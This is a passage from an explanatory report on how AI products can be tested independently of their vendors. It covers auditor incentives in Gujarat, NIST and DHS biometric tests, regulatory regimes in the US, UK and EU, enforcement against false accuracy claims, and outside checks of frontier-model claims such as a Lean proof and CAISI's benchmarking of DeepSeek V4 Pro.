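Reproduction means repeating the vendor's test on the same data to check the published figure. Replication means running the test on new cases to see whether the claim holds beyond the vendor's data.

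Reproduction can expose dropped cases, arithmetic errors and weak results hidden in an average. It probably would not have exposed the problem with Epic's original sepsis model, which lay in the definition of sepsis.

| What the vendor hands over | For reproduction | For replication |
|---|---|---|
| The exact version and settings, or access to them | Yes, unless the tester only rechecks the scoring | Yes |
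| Test cases and correct answers | Yes | No |
| The output for every case, including repeated runs | Yes | No, because the tester produces new output |
| Scoring rules and reasons for excluding cases | Yes | Yes |
| Where the training data came from | No | Enough to rule out overlap with the new cases |

Replicating a vendor's result with new test cases requires less of the vendor's private material than rerunning the original test. A vendor that can't release its test cases because they contain patient records can still let someone else test the product. If the new result is much worse, the tester may also need the original cases to find out why.

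### The auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence on who should choose and pay testers comes from pollution audits of factories. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where plants with high pollution potential must submit a yearly audit. The plants hired and paid their own auditors.

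The system already had safeguards. Audit teams had to renew their certificates every two years, no firm could audit a plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed inaccurate reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost roughly 40,000. At that price, many auditors could not have been taking all the measurements they reported.

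Working with the regulator, the researchers randomly moved about half of 473 plants to a new system with four parts:

1. A lottery assigned each plant its auditor.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-measure a random 20% of the readings.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the re-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

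The researchers also re-checked some plants under the old system. Auditors had reported that 93% of plants met the limit for airborne particles, but only 41% of the re-checks were within it. Auditors reported 73% of their readings as just below the limit (between 75% and 100% of it), but only 19% of the re-checks fell in that range. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit.

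The new system cut these false reports by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Pollution also fell by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. The dirtiest plants cut their emissions most, probably because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for them.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported higher pollution where the new rules applied. So the improvement did not come only from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones.

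Duflo and colleagues can't say how much each part contributed, because they introduced the first three together and began paying everyone in the new system for accuracy a year later. They argue that the parts depend on each other. An auditor whose work wasn't re-checked could accept the higher fee and also take a bribe, and if clients chose their own auditors, auditors would still win clients by being lenient.

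### How far the result carries over to software

Duflo and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to other industries. But the conflict of interest is the same when an AI vendor hires its own tester, and re-checks should be easier for software. A factory's emissions can change between the audit and the re-check, which typically happens ten days later, but a second laboratory can run the same version of a chatbot on the same questions. If that laboratory re-checks a random 20% of results, a tester who falsifies five has a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of having at least one of them re-checked.

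Measurement is harder to transfer from Gujarat to AI scribes. Gujarat had legal limits for each pollutant and a standard way to measure it, but even careful raters disagree about the quality of a medical note. Paying testers to agree with other raters could therefore discourage a strict tester who is right. It would be safer to base such pay on errors that are easy to verify, such as a wrong drug.

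Enforcement also differs. Gujarat's regulator had cut off the water or electricity of about 10% of the plants in the year before the experiment, so plants had good reason to respond to honest reports. Most AI vendors face no similar penalty unless buyers refuse to buy from them. The researchers raised the money for the central pool themselves, so the study did not test whether a compulsory charge on the plants would work.

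### Hidden images at NIST

Governments can also do the testing themselves. NIST, the US standards institute, has tested face recognition for more than two decades, according to AFCEA, a defence technology association. Vendors from any country may send NIST their software, which NIST runs on images it keeps private. NIST says it tests iris recognition the same way, on "datasets sequestered at NIST".

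This keeps the test images hidden from the vendor and the vendor's software hidden from its competitors. *Face Recognition Vendor Test Ongoing Frequently Asked Questions* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) begins its answer to developers who asked for examples of the image types with "In short, no". NIST also accepts only one submission every four months from each developer in its main face recognition tests, so a developer gets at most about three scores a year. That makes it hard to tune software to the hidden images by trial and error.

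NIST posts results on its website as soon as they are ready, so developers can't hold back a poor score either. Identity Week's *NIST to hold new round of face recognition algorithm evaluation* reported this policy when continuous testing began. Participation is free, at least in the video test described in NIST's *FRTE Face In Video Evaluation (FIVE) 2024* (2024), so taxpayers pay for the testing.

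NIST's face recognition results let buyers compare vendors' algorithms, which vendors' brochures do not. More than 350 algorithms have taken the one-to-one test, which checks whether two photos show the same person. One from Iris ID ranked 112th in its best category. At a setting that lets through one impostor in a million, it rejected 1.08% of genuine matches, according to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*.

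Good vendors also benefit from such a test. Singal (2026) reports in *New NIST FRTE 1:N results illustrate facial recognition accuracy’s multidimensionality* that TrueSight Laboratories, a little-known American developer, rose sharply in the rankings for searching a large database. It could show its accuracy without a famous customer.

A high rank alone is not enough to justify a purchase. *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (Singal, 2026) reports that, in the September results, the leaders differed from one category to another and gaps between demographic groups persisted. Accuracy also depends on picture quality. The National Academies report that the leading algorithms of 2023 found the right person in 99.9% of searches of 12 million mugshots, but these were standardised photographs taken under mostly ideal conditions.

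The software a vendor delivers may also differ from the software that was tested. NIST tests prototypes, and Biometric Update's *Iris biometric verification, palm prints tests and cheat sheets coming from NIST* describes plans for a report on the gap between those prototypes and the products in the field. A buyer can require the vendor to state in the contract which tested version, if any, it will deliver.

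### Whole systems at Homeland Security

The US Department of Homeland Security tests more of the process of proving identity online. For its 2025 trials at a facility in Maryland, it recruited 1,632 volunteers to test how well 16 products matched a selfie to an identity document, according to Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones*.

The department set minimum thresholds and stricter goals, then tested three tasks separately.

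| Task | Products | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Match a selfie to the photo on an ID | 16 | Ten met every threshold and five of them met the main goals, but three wrongly rejected more than half of genuine matches |
| Tell genuine IDs from fakes | 7 | One met the thresholds for both kinds of error |
| Detect spoofing while the user follows instructions | 6 | Three caught enough spoofs |
| Detect spoofing without instructions | 12 | One caught enough spoofs |

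The worst document checker rejected more than 97% of genuine IDs and accepted more than 10% of fraudulent ones, according to Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective*. A fake ID was therefore at least three times as likely to be accepted as a genuine one. Another product rejected only 0.6% of genuine IDs but accepted 13.8% of fakes. That product would look excellent in a vendor demonstration that used only real driving licences.

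The choice of impostors mattered just as much. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field* reports that in the selfie test, the median product's false match rate was 11 times higher when the impostor belonged to a similar demographic group. Thieves can choose whose ID to use, so a false match rate based on random pairs of people makes a product look safer than it is.

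Homeland Security publishes these results under code names, which makes them much less useful to buyers. Vendors that did well can identify themselves, as Paravision did in *Only Vendor to Meet All Goals, Including Resistance to Look-Alike Fraud*. Shufti also identified itself and reported 50 false matches in 250,000 attempts by demographically similar impostors. That rate, 0.02%, is twice the department's goal, though Shufti called it strong resistance. In the spoofing test, Paravision and Idemia Public Security identified themselves, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable*.

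The vendor of the worst document checker has no reason to identify itself. A buyer can ask every bidder whether it took part, in which tests, and under which code names. A bidder that took part but won't answer probably did badly.

### The Pentagon's rule on contractors

Before the US military can put a major weapon into full production, troops have to test it under realistic combat conditions. Under 10 U.S.C. 4171, the contractor's employees may not take part in conducting this operational test, and companies that helped develop the weapon may not help set the criteria for judging it.

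Engineers who built a system know how to avoid its faults and can fix them on the spot, so a test with their help may not show how the system will work for soldiers. The law makes an exception for jobs that contractor staff will also do in combat, such as maintenance. AI buyers could adopt the same principle. If a vendor's workers correct the output during a test, they should do the same after the sale, at the price the vendor quoted.

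Buyers can have a conflict of interest too. Congress created the Pentagon's independent testing office in 1983, partly because it doubted what the armed services reported about weapons they wanted to buy. The office approves plans for operational tests and reports the results to Congress. A hospital manager who has spent a year promoting an AI scribe has a similar conflict, so somebody else should judge whether it meets the pass mark.

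In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the testing office cut to 46 people, about half its previous staff, and ended its contractor support. He said a review had found redundant work and functions that no law required, and that these slowed weapons delivery. The Pentagon expected to save more than $300 million a year. Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, called the decision reckless and warned that troops could end up with flawed systems.

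The cut makes sense if the office was mostly repeating work that the services' own testers had done well, but it also removed many of the people who could judge that work. The office oversees more than 200 programmes, so each remaining employee has more than four to cover. The savings also look modest next to the cost of a failed weapon. In 1985 the Pentagon cancelled the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun after poor results in operational tests, having spent about $1.8 billion on it. That equals six years of the promised savings, even before adjusting for inflation.

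### Licensed verification organisations

No government could test every AI product, so several US states have turned to independent verification organisations, which are private bodies licensed by the state to check whether an AI system meets stated requirements. California passed a law in September 2026 that lets such bodies apply for official status but does not require anyone to use them. Connecticut is running a pilot with up to five organisations.

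*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) sets out how a system of independent verification could work. It criticises lawmakers for concentrating on catastrophic risks from the largest AI developers, when most organisations need to know how a product will perform in their own work.

They want each finding to apply only to a named version, used for a stated purpose, by particular users and with particular data and connected software. The report should also list what the testers did not examine. If a body approves version 4 of a scribe for quiet family practices, an emergency department can't rely on that approval, and neither can a family practice that has moved to version 5. Each update would need a review and, if necessary, a new test.

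The proposed rules on conflicts of interest resemble those for financial auditors. Evaluators could not assess a company if they or their close relatives own shares in it. A verification body could not sell advice or repairs to the companies it evaluates. It would earn nothing extra for a favourable result or for finding more faults.

Personal ties are harder to regulate. Kalkar and colleagues note that many evaluators share social circles and beliefs about AI with the developers' staff. Kalkar and colleagues also have an interest of their own, since several of them work for organisations that evaluate AI and might gain business from these rules.

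### Cost, delay, secrets and competition for clients

Sharing a test takes much less work than repeating it. The test of 20 AI scribes on 30 recordings described earlier would take raters about 300 hours, or 15,000 hours if 50 hospitals each ran it. Each hospital would still need to check products on its own patients, but a shared test can reduce the number of products it has to check.

Kalkar and colleagues want AI companies to pay for verification through compulsory fees on a sliding scale. Buyers would probably still pay part of this through higher prices, but they already pay for products that don't work. Some uses don't need outside verification. The same model might need it for screening job applicants but not for drafting emails.

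Delay is a more serious problem, because leading laboratories release a new model about every two months. If a test takes 45 days and the product changes every 60, the results will apply to the current version only a quarter of the time. The buyer can ask the vendor to keep the tested version running until the next version passes. For a small update, the tester could run a shorter set of new cases within days and repeat the full test once a year. Security fixes can't always wait, so the contract should let the vendor install them at once and have them tested afterwards.

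Trade secrets are a weaker objection to testing than vendors suggest. Developers have sent NIST hundreds of algorithms without making their code public. Kalkar and colleagues propose secure rooms, confidentiality agreements and an arbitrator to settle disputes over access for cases where testers need internal documents. The public would get a short statement of the scope, result and limits, while the company and the licensing body would get the full report.

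Under this plan, testers could also report that they had too little evidence to reach a conclusion, so a vendor would not pass by withholding documents. Public buyers also need contracts that give testers access. When Michigan's state auditor examined the unemployment agency's software, the agency depended on its supplier for the data and could not provide complete records on time.

Competition between testers can lower the quality of testing if the vendor is the customer. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid agencies to rate their securities, and a bank that did not get the top rating from one agency could go to another. To prevent this in AI testing, Kalkar and colleagues propose that an administrator collect the fees and assign the testers. Companies could object to a tester's conflict of interest or lack of expertise, but could not choose a replacement.

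Their proposal differs from the Gujarat experiment in two ways. A committee would choose among the bidders, whereas Gujarat used a lottery. Testers would also get the full fee for following an approved plan, whether or not a re-check confirmed their results, although they could lose future assignments or their licence for poor work. A lottery would leave less room for lobbying than a committee would, and the re-checks could help decide who stays on the list of qualified testers.

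Most of the bodies that would run this system do not exist yet, but buyers could start with a smaller version. Ten hospitals could pay into a shared fund, agree on three competent laboratories and draw lots to decide which one tests each product. One of the other two would re-check a random fifth of the cases, without the first laboratory knowing which cases.

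## What do regulators require, and what can they do about false claims?

As of December 2026, few rules require anyone outside the vendor to run an AI system on cases the vendor has not seen. Hospitals that share the cost of an independent laboratory are doing more than the law requires of most vendors. Regulators check some AI systems before they go on sale, and government buyers can write testing into their contracts. If a vendor makes a false claim, consumer protection authorities can sue or negotiate a settlement.

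### What the FDA sees before a medical device goes on sale

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews AI systems that count as medical devices, such as software that looks for tumours on scans. Most go through 510(k) clearance, in which the vendor shows that its product is about as safe and effective as a similar one already on the market. The vendor usually supports this with its own performance tests. The riskiest devices need premarket approval, for which the vendor must show directly that the device is safe and effective.

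Most of the published evidence on medical AI devices comes from past records. *How medical AI devices are evaluated* (Eric Wu and colleagues, 2021) reviewed the FDA's public summaries of 130 AI devices. Vendors had tested 126 of them only on existing data, and 93 summaries did not mention testing at more than one site. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) examined 903 devices and found clinical performance studies for 505. Only 41 of the studies were prospective, meaning the researchers planned the test before collecting the data, and 12 were randomised.

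FDA reviewers see more than the public summaries contain, so the evidence may be somewhat better than those summaries show. Testing on past records can also be good enough for a stable task. But the Toronto kidney model, which failed on new images, could have passed a review based only on old ones.

Many products that affect patients never go through FDA review. Under a 2016 law, software is generally not a medical device if it only handles administration or records. The law also exempts some software that advises clinicians, if the clinicians can check the basis for its advice. AI scribes that only draft notes generally reach the market without FDA review. Hundreds of hospitals used Epic's original sepsis model, which did not have FDA clearance. In 2022 the agency issued guidance that treated such software as a device.

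The FDA can also approve a plan for future updates along with the product, and the vendor can then make those updates without a new review. A buyer should therefore ask which version the FDA cleared and what the vendor may change under the plan.

### AI scribes in England

NHS England published guidance on AI scribes in April 2025. NHS England expects vendors and health organisations to complete clinical safety and data protection assessments, and it expects the organisations to monitor the product in use. It also considers a scribe that uses generative AI to summarise conversations likely to be a medical device, which would need at least Class I registration with the MHRA, the UK's medicines and devices regulator. The guidance does not set a maximum error rate.

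In Britain, the maker of ordinary Class I software decides that its product belongs in the lowest risk class, declares that it meets the rules and registers it. Nobody else tests the product first, and the MHRA warns that registration is not a form of approval. Ontario's auditor cites Class I registration as a safeguard, but for this software it is self-attestation, in the terms used for Ontario's tender.

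Registration is still useful because it identifies a company that is legally responsible for the product, must keep technical records and must report serious incidents. If a scribe starts inventing drug doses, the MHRA knows whose records to demand. A hospital that wants to know how often this happens has to measure it or find someone who has already measured it.

Devices in higher classes need an assessment by an outside body. EU device law usually puts software that informs diagnosis or treatment in one of those classes, so a product that its maker can register in Britain without an outside assessment may need one in France. In January 2026, NHS England published a registry of scribe suppliers, which certify their own compliance.

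### Who checks a system under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets rules for two groups of "high-risk" systems. The first group covers sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, credit scoring and exam marking. The second covers AI systems that are products, or safety components of products, that need outside assessment under the laws listed in Annex I, including those on medical devices.

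Before selling a high-risk system, the vendor needs a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the act's requirements. National authorities approve the outside assessors, which are called notified bodies. The table combines the procedures in the European Commission's *Article 43* with the changes and dates in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026).

| System | Who assesses it | Rules apply from |
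|---|---|---|
| Most Annex III uses, such as hiring | The vendor | 2 December 2027 |
| Biometrics, such as searching for a face in a crowd | The vendor or a notified body if the vendor has fully applied official standards, otherwise a notified body | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products under Annex I, such as medical devices | Whoever assesses the product under its own law, which is often a notified body | 2 August 2028 |

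According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex VI*, a vendor that assesses itself must verify its quality management system, examine its technical documents, and confirm that its development process and monitoring match those documents. It does not have to let an outsider try the system.

The act will give buyers more information by requiring vendors of high-risk systems to state accuracy levels, and the measures behind them, in the instructions for use. Many vendors left performance results off the GovAI fact sheets, which vendors of high-risk systems could not do in these instructions. But the act sets no minimum accuracy level, and vendors can still choose favourable test cases if nobody checks them.

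A notified body can go further by inspecting test data, and it must run suitable tests itself if the vendor's tests don't satisfy it. For most biometric systems, however, the vendor may choose any notified body, much as factories in Gujarat chose their own auditors. Under the European rule, a public authority instead assesses systems meant for police, immigration and asylum authorities.

Missing standards could lead to stricter checks for biometrics vendors. A biometrics vendor can assess itself only if it has applied official standards, or common specifications that the Commission issues in their place. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, lists one published standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, and the others are still in development. If nothing else is ready by December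 2027, biometrics vendors will have to use a notified body. Software that only confirms that people are who they claim to be, as Ontario's identity service does, falls outside the biometrics category.

The European Union postponed both dates in July 2026, by 16 months for Annex III and a year for Annex I, because standards and national authorities were not ready. A system lawfully on the market before its date can stay on sale without meeting the new requirements unless its design changes significantly. A firm that buys hiring software in 2029 may therefore get a product that nobody, including the vendor, has assessed under the act. The buyer can find out by asking the vendor when it first sold that model and what has changed since.

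This part of the act may stop covering medical devices. Medical Device Network describes a Commission proposal to assess AI-enabled medical devices under device law alone.

### Testing on real people before a sale

The AI Act also lets vendors, alone or with a future customer, test high-risk systems in real conditions before putting them on the market. Since the 2026 changes, this covers medical devices as well as most Annex III uses. A hospital could join a pilot this way, but it would still have to follow the separate laws on medical research.

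artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 60* sets out the conditions. The vendor submits a plan to the national authority and needs its approval. If the authority does not answer within 30 days, the plan counts as approved, except in countries whose law does not allow silent approval. The test can last six months, and the vendor can extend it by another six. People who take part must first give informed consent, after learning about the test's aims and possible inconvenience, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 61*.

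The 24-week trial of AI scribes in Wisconsin would have fitted within the first six months, but Sweden's breast screening trial, which took about 20 months just to enrol the women, would have been too long. More importantly, these tests are optional. A vendor can instead assess its hiring software on past applications, so a buyer that wants a trial in real conditions still has to ask for one.

### What US agencies must do when they buy AI

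The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) gives federal agencies their main instructions on buying AI. Its memorandum M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), covers contracts that agencies put out for bids from 30 September 2025, and later renewals of older contracts. It exempts national security systems and common commercial products that include some AI, such as a word processor that suggests text.

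OMB's advice on demonstrations is good. It says agencies "should" seek detailed demonstrations and tests "where practicable", in conditions close to those in which they will use the system, including on their own networks. But an agency could follow this advice and still let the vendor choose the cases, see them in advance and explain away the errors. OMB also "strongly" encourages agencies to tie contracts to measured performance, but does not require it.

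The White House still listed M-25-22 among its memoranda in early July 2026, with no successor. Other measures have added to it.

| Measure | Required | Encouraged or optional |
|---|---|---|
| M-25-22, on buying AI (April 2025) | Agencies update their purchasing procedures, and staff from several fields identify the risks of each purchase | Realistic demonstrations and tests; contracts tied to performance |
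| M-25-21, on using AI (April 2025) | Testing before use and an impact assessment for "high-impact" AI, unless the agency grants a waiver | The same steps for other AI |
| M-26-04, on language models (December 2025) | Contract terms on factual accuracy and ideological neutrality; documents from the vendor | Independent tests of the model |
| Contract clause from the General Services Administration (October 2026) | The vendor reports harmful changes within seven days | The government's own assessments |
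| CAISI agreement on USAi (March 2026) | Nothing from agencies or vendors outside the agreement | Use of shared methods, tools and checklists |

The strongest testing rule, in the second row, covers high-impact AI. This is AI whose output is the main basis for decisions with serious effects, for example on somebody's health, benefits or civil rights. According to Federal Budget IQ's *White House Shifts AI Policy Direction*, the required safeguards include pre-deployment testing, and agencies must report waivers publicly. But the rule only requires testing before the agency uses the system, which may be after it has signed the contract. An agency that finds a serious fault then can refuse to use the system but may still owe the vendor money, so it would do better to run the same test before signing.

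M-26-04 adds a requirement that vendors of language models supply documents that describe the training process and give benchmark scores for accuracy and bias, according to GovCIO Media's *White House Releases New Guidance Expanding Federal AI Oversight*. These documents are useful, but a benchmark score from the vendor is still a vendor test report. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their policies. The memorandum expires two years after its issue unless OMB's director decides otherwise, according to OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025).

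The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs shared purchasing for the government, has gone further with a contract clause that took effect on 19 October 2026. Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the government may run automated assessments of a language model for truthfulness, safety and other factors, and may suspend its use at any time. The vendor has seven days to report a material change that worsens the model's performance or truthfulness. GSA can use the clause without formal rulemaking, and it stays in force until the agency withdraws it or turns it into a regulation.

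The reporting rule relies on the vendor to decide whether a change is material, but the vendor may not know how the change affects a particular office. An agency that keeps 300 test cases of its own can run them every month and compare the results, whether or not the vendor has reported a change.

### The CAISI agreement

Most agencies don't have the staff to design such tests. In March 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that tests advanced AI models, agreed to help GSA evaluate models on USAi, a platform where federal employees can try AI tools from several companies. NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026) promises methods for measuring performance and security "within real-world user workflows", and tools to track a model's performance after an agency starts using it.

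GSA says the two will also write guidelines and checklists that other agencies "can use". Agencies don't have to use them, and the agreement does not make good test results a condition of a purchase. The agreement is still useful, because an agency that has never written a test set can start from a tested method and spend its time on the test cases.

More than 25 agencies used the platform by June 2026, and GSA planned to add 16 more by the end of the year, according to *GSA Plans to Expand AI Evaluation Platform to 16 More Federal Agencies* (Bordoloi, 2026). The platform was free at the time, but GSA planned to recover its costs from agencies in the fiscal year that began in October 2026. Charging per test could discourage small agencies from testing, which a flat fee would avoid.

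When the agreement was announced, GSA did not answer questions about how it evaluated models, what scoring rules it would use or whether it would publish results, according to FedScoop's *GSA, NIST team up to evaluate AI before agency deployments*. Publication matters most to buyers outside the federal government. A city could learn from a federal test of a chatbot on benefits questions, but only if it can see the general type of questions asked, the chatbot version tested and the error rate.

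### Evidence before the claim

The US has a strong rule against false claims that applies after a vendor has made them. The FTC can act against deceptive advertising, and since a 1972 case against the drug company Pfizer it has held that an advertiser needs a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it. If an advertisement refers to a particular level of proof, such as "tests show 98%", the advertiser must have that proof. For other claims, the FTC considers how much harm a false claim would do, what the evidence would cost and what experts would consider enough.

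This makes enforcement much easier, because the FTC can win by showing that the vendor lacked adequate evidence when the advertisement ran, without proving that the product fails. A favourable test done after the complaint would not excuse the earlier claim.

Workado, an American company, sold a tool for detecting whether a person or an AI had written a text, and advertised it as 98% accurate. In April 2025, the FTC alleged that independent testing had found 53% accuracy on general-purpose text, barely better than tossing a coin. Workado had said it developed the tool using a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries, but the FTC alleged that the underlying model had been trained to work well only on academic writing.

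A teacher who relied on such a tool could have accused an honest student of cheating. The August 2025 final order bars Workado from making claims about the tool's effectiveness without competent and reliable evidence. It also requires the company to keep that evidence and email its customers about the settlement. Workado paid no fine and neither admitted nor denied the allegations.

### The hallucination rate at Pieces Technologies

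States can bring similar cases under their own consumer laws. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that summarises patients' conditions and treatment for hospital staff. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" below 0.001%, or fewer than one per 100,000. The Texas attorney general alleged that the figures were probably inaccurate and might have deceived hospitals, at least four of which were giving the company patient data. The two sides settled in September 2024.

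Pieces denied any wrongdoing and said it had represented its hallucination rate accurately. It also said the attorney general's press release misrepresented the settlement, which did not mention any danger to patients. Texas did not publish a rate of its own, so the public record does not show the correct rate.

The claim would take a lot of evidence to support. By the rule of three, a company would need to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe hallucinations to be 95% confident that the rate was below one in 100,000. If a clinician took five minutes to check each summary against the patient's record, the work would take 25,000 hours. Counting only the errors that users report would take far less work, but it would miss every error that nobody noticed. The measured rate also depends on which errors count as "severe".

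The settlement imposed no fine, but it dealt with this problem quite well. For five years, if Pieces advertises such a measure, it must either explain what the measure means and how the company calculated it, or hire an independent auditor and keep its advertising consistent with the auditor's findings. It must also tell customers about known risks and limits. A hospital could copy those terms into its own contract with any vendor.

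### Why enforcement leaves gaps

Authorities brought these cases after customers had bought the products. Schools that signed with Evolv in April 2022 waited more than two and a half years for the FTC's order. Authorities often learn about a false claim only when a customer complains, a journalist investigates or a product fails in public.

The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive claim of this kind, and in 2021 the Supreme Court ended the agency's most common way of getting customers' money back. If the company later breaks an FTC order, it can face penalties of up to $53,088 per violation. A vendor may reasonably conclude that it can exaggerate until somebody stops it. Lying to a federal buyer is riskier, because the government can sue for three times its losses if a vendor knowingly makes a false claim for payment. Signed statements help in such cases, even if nobody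 checks them at first, because they record exactly what the vendor promised.

Settlements also do little to establish how to test a product. The Evolv and Workado orders require competent and reliable evidence but set no detection rate, error limit or number of cases. Experts largely agree on what counts as good evidence for face recognition but not yet for AI scribes, so a scribe vendor could defend a small test with lenient raters. Since most companies settle, courts rarely have to decide whether such a test is good enough.

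Vague claims mostly escape enforcement because a phrase like "highly accurate" is hard to disprove. A figure such as "98% accurate" can be checked, so a cautious lawyer may advise a vendor to remove it. Enforcement could then leave buyers with less information. Disclosure rules such as the AI Act's help to prevent this, because the vendor has to give a figure and can be penalized if it is false.

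Enforcement also depends on politics, and even a final order may not last. In December 2025 the FTC set aside an order it had imposed a year earlier on Rytr, whose AI tool could write fake customer reviews. The White House had told the agency to review orders that might burden AI innovation. The Rytr case was not about accuracy claims.

### The case against stricter rules

Stricter rules would also have drawbacks. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the AI Act already regulates too much and demands too much of high-risk systems. She calls the 2026 changes largely cosmetic and thinks the EU has only bought itself time. EU lawmakers partly agree about the burden, writing in the amending regulation that late standards and unprepared authorities had made compliance harder than expected. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus Provisional Deal Announced* welcomed the delay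 because makers of AI medical devices would otherwise have had to prepare without knowing exactly which requirements to meet.

Delay can hurt patients too. Sweden's screening trial took about five years from first enrolment to final results. If regulators had required those results before any sale, clinics would have waited that long for useful software, and the version they got would have been out of date. A large company could survive that wait more easily than a start-up, so strict rules might also leave buyers with fewer vendors.

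These are strong arguments against requiring a long trial for every product, but much weaker ones against requiring vendors to publish the details of tests they have already run. Publishing would cost vendors little beyond any sales they lost because buyers knew those details.

Regulators could reserve outside testing for products that can do serious harm without anyone noticing. A sepsis model that misses two thirds of cases belongs in that group, since doctors get no sign that it has missed one. A tool that drafts meeting invitations does not, because its users can see its mistakes. AI scribes fall in between. Doctors can easily overlook omissions in a draft, so there is a good case for testing scribes for omissions, even if regulators leave other testing of scribes to buyers.

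## Can outsiders reproduce what AI laboratories say their models can do?

Many AI products run on a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, which the vendor rents from a laboratory such as OpenAI or Anthropic. The laboratory publishes its own scores and success stories when it launches the model, and outsiders can test the model once it is on sale. Some claims take minutes of computer time to check, others need many hours of expert grading, and a few can't be settled without the laboratory's records.

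### Proofs that a computer can check

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with Claude, the company's model. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

The code was too long for anyone to read, but volunteers confirmed the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis within a day. According to KIberblick's *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis* (2026), they used four criteria that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had published nine days earlier. The Lean community's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains how the proof met each one.

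1. **The statement is the right one.** A prover could cheat by proving something easier under the same name. The volunteers used the definition in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. David Loeffler and Michael Stoll had already presented a formal statement of the hypothesis in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), so Alpöge could not word it to suit his proof.
2. **The code compiles.** Dozens of people compiled it and got the same output file.
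3. **The code proves that statement.** Two independent tools compared Alpöge's theorem with the one in Mathlib and found an exact match.
4. **The proof is valid.** Several checking programs, written in different programming languages, accepted it. Two of them come with a mathematical proof that they cannot accept a false one. All of them read an exported data file instead of the original code, so malicious code hidden in the original could not have interfered.

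Anyone with a large computer can repeat the check. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) provides a 7.7-gigabyte download and the commands to run. The fastest checker needs about 50 gigabytes of memory and took less than four minutes on 64 processor threads. Sutherland also confirmed that the proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms, so it does not assume its conclusion.

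Sutherland, who works at MIT, ran these checks with Claude Code, a tool made by Anthropic, whose model had found the proof. That would be a serious conflict of interest in a test of AI scribes, but it hardly matters here because a sceptic can run the same file through a different checker without using any Anthropic product.

Checking the proof does not measure how much of the work Claude did, because a valid proof looks the same however many hints the mathematician gave. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge as saying that he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof also doesn't show how many other famous problems the laboratory tried, so it provides no success rate. KIberblick pointed out two days after the release that nobody yet understood the proof.

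The proof is still overwhelming evidence that the system can do the task at least once. Few buyers have work that a computer can check so completely. Software comes closest, because a buyer can run automatic tests on the code, but those tests cover only the situations somebody thought to include.

### DeepSeek's scores and CAISI's

Laboratories mostly describe their models with benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks marked in a fixed way. An outsider can rerun a public benchmark for the price of the computing. The harder problem is that the laboratory chooses which benchmarks to report.

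CAISI (2026), the model-testing centre at NIST, evaluated V4 Pro, a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. V4 Pro is open-weight, so anyone can download it and run it on their own computers. In DeepSeek's own results, it was about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. CAISI found that it performed more like GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

CAISI used nine benchmarks in five fields: hacking, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. Two of the benchmarks were held-out tests. The table averages the six public benchmarks in software, science and mathematics, and lists the other three separately.

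| | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six public benchmarks, average | 92% | 87% | 85% | 88% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking puzzles) | 71% | 46% | 32% | 32%, partly estimated |
| PortBench (rewriting software in another programming language), held out | 78% | 60% | 41% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 semi-private set (abstract puzzles), held out | 79% | 63% | – | 46% |
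| CAISI's overall rating | 1260 | 999 | 749 | 800 |

DeepSeek V4 Pro was slightly ahead of Opus 4.6 on the six public benchmarks but 14 to 17 points behind on the other three, none of which appeared in DeepSeek's report.

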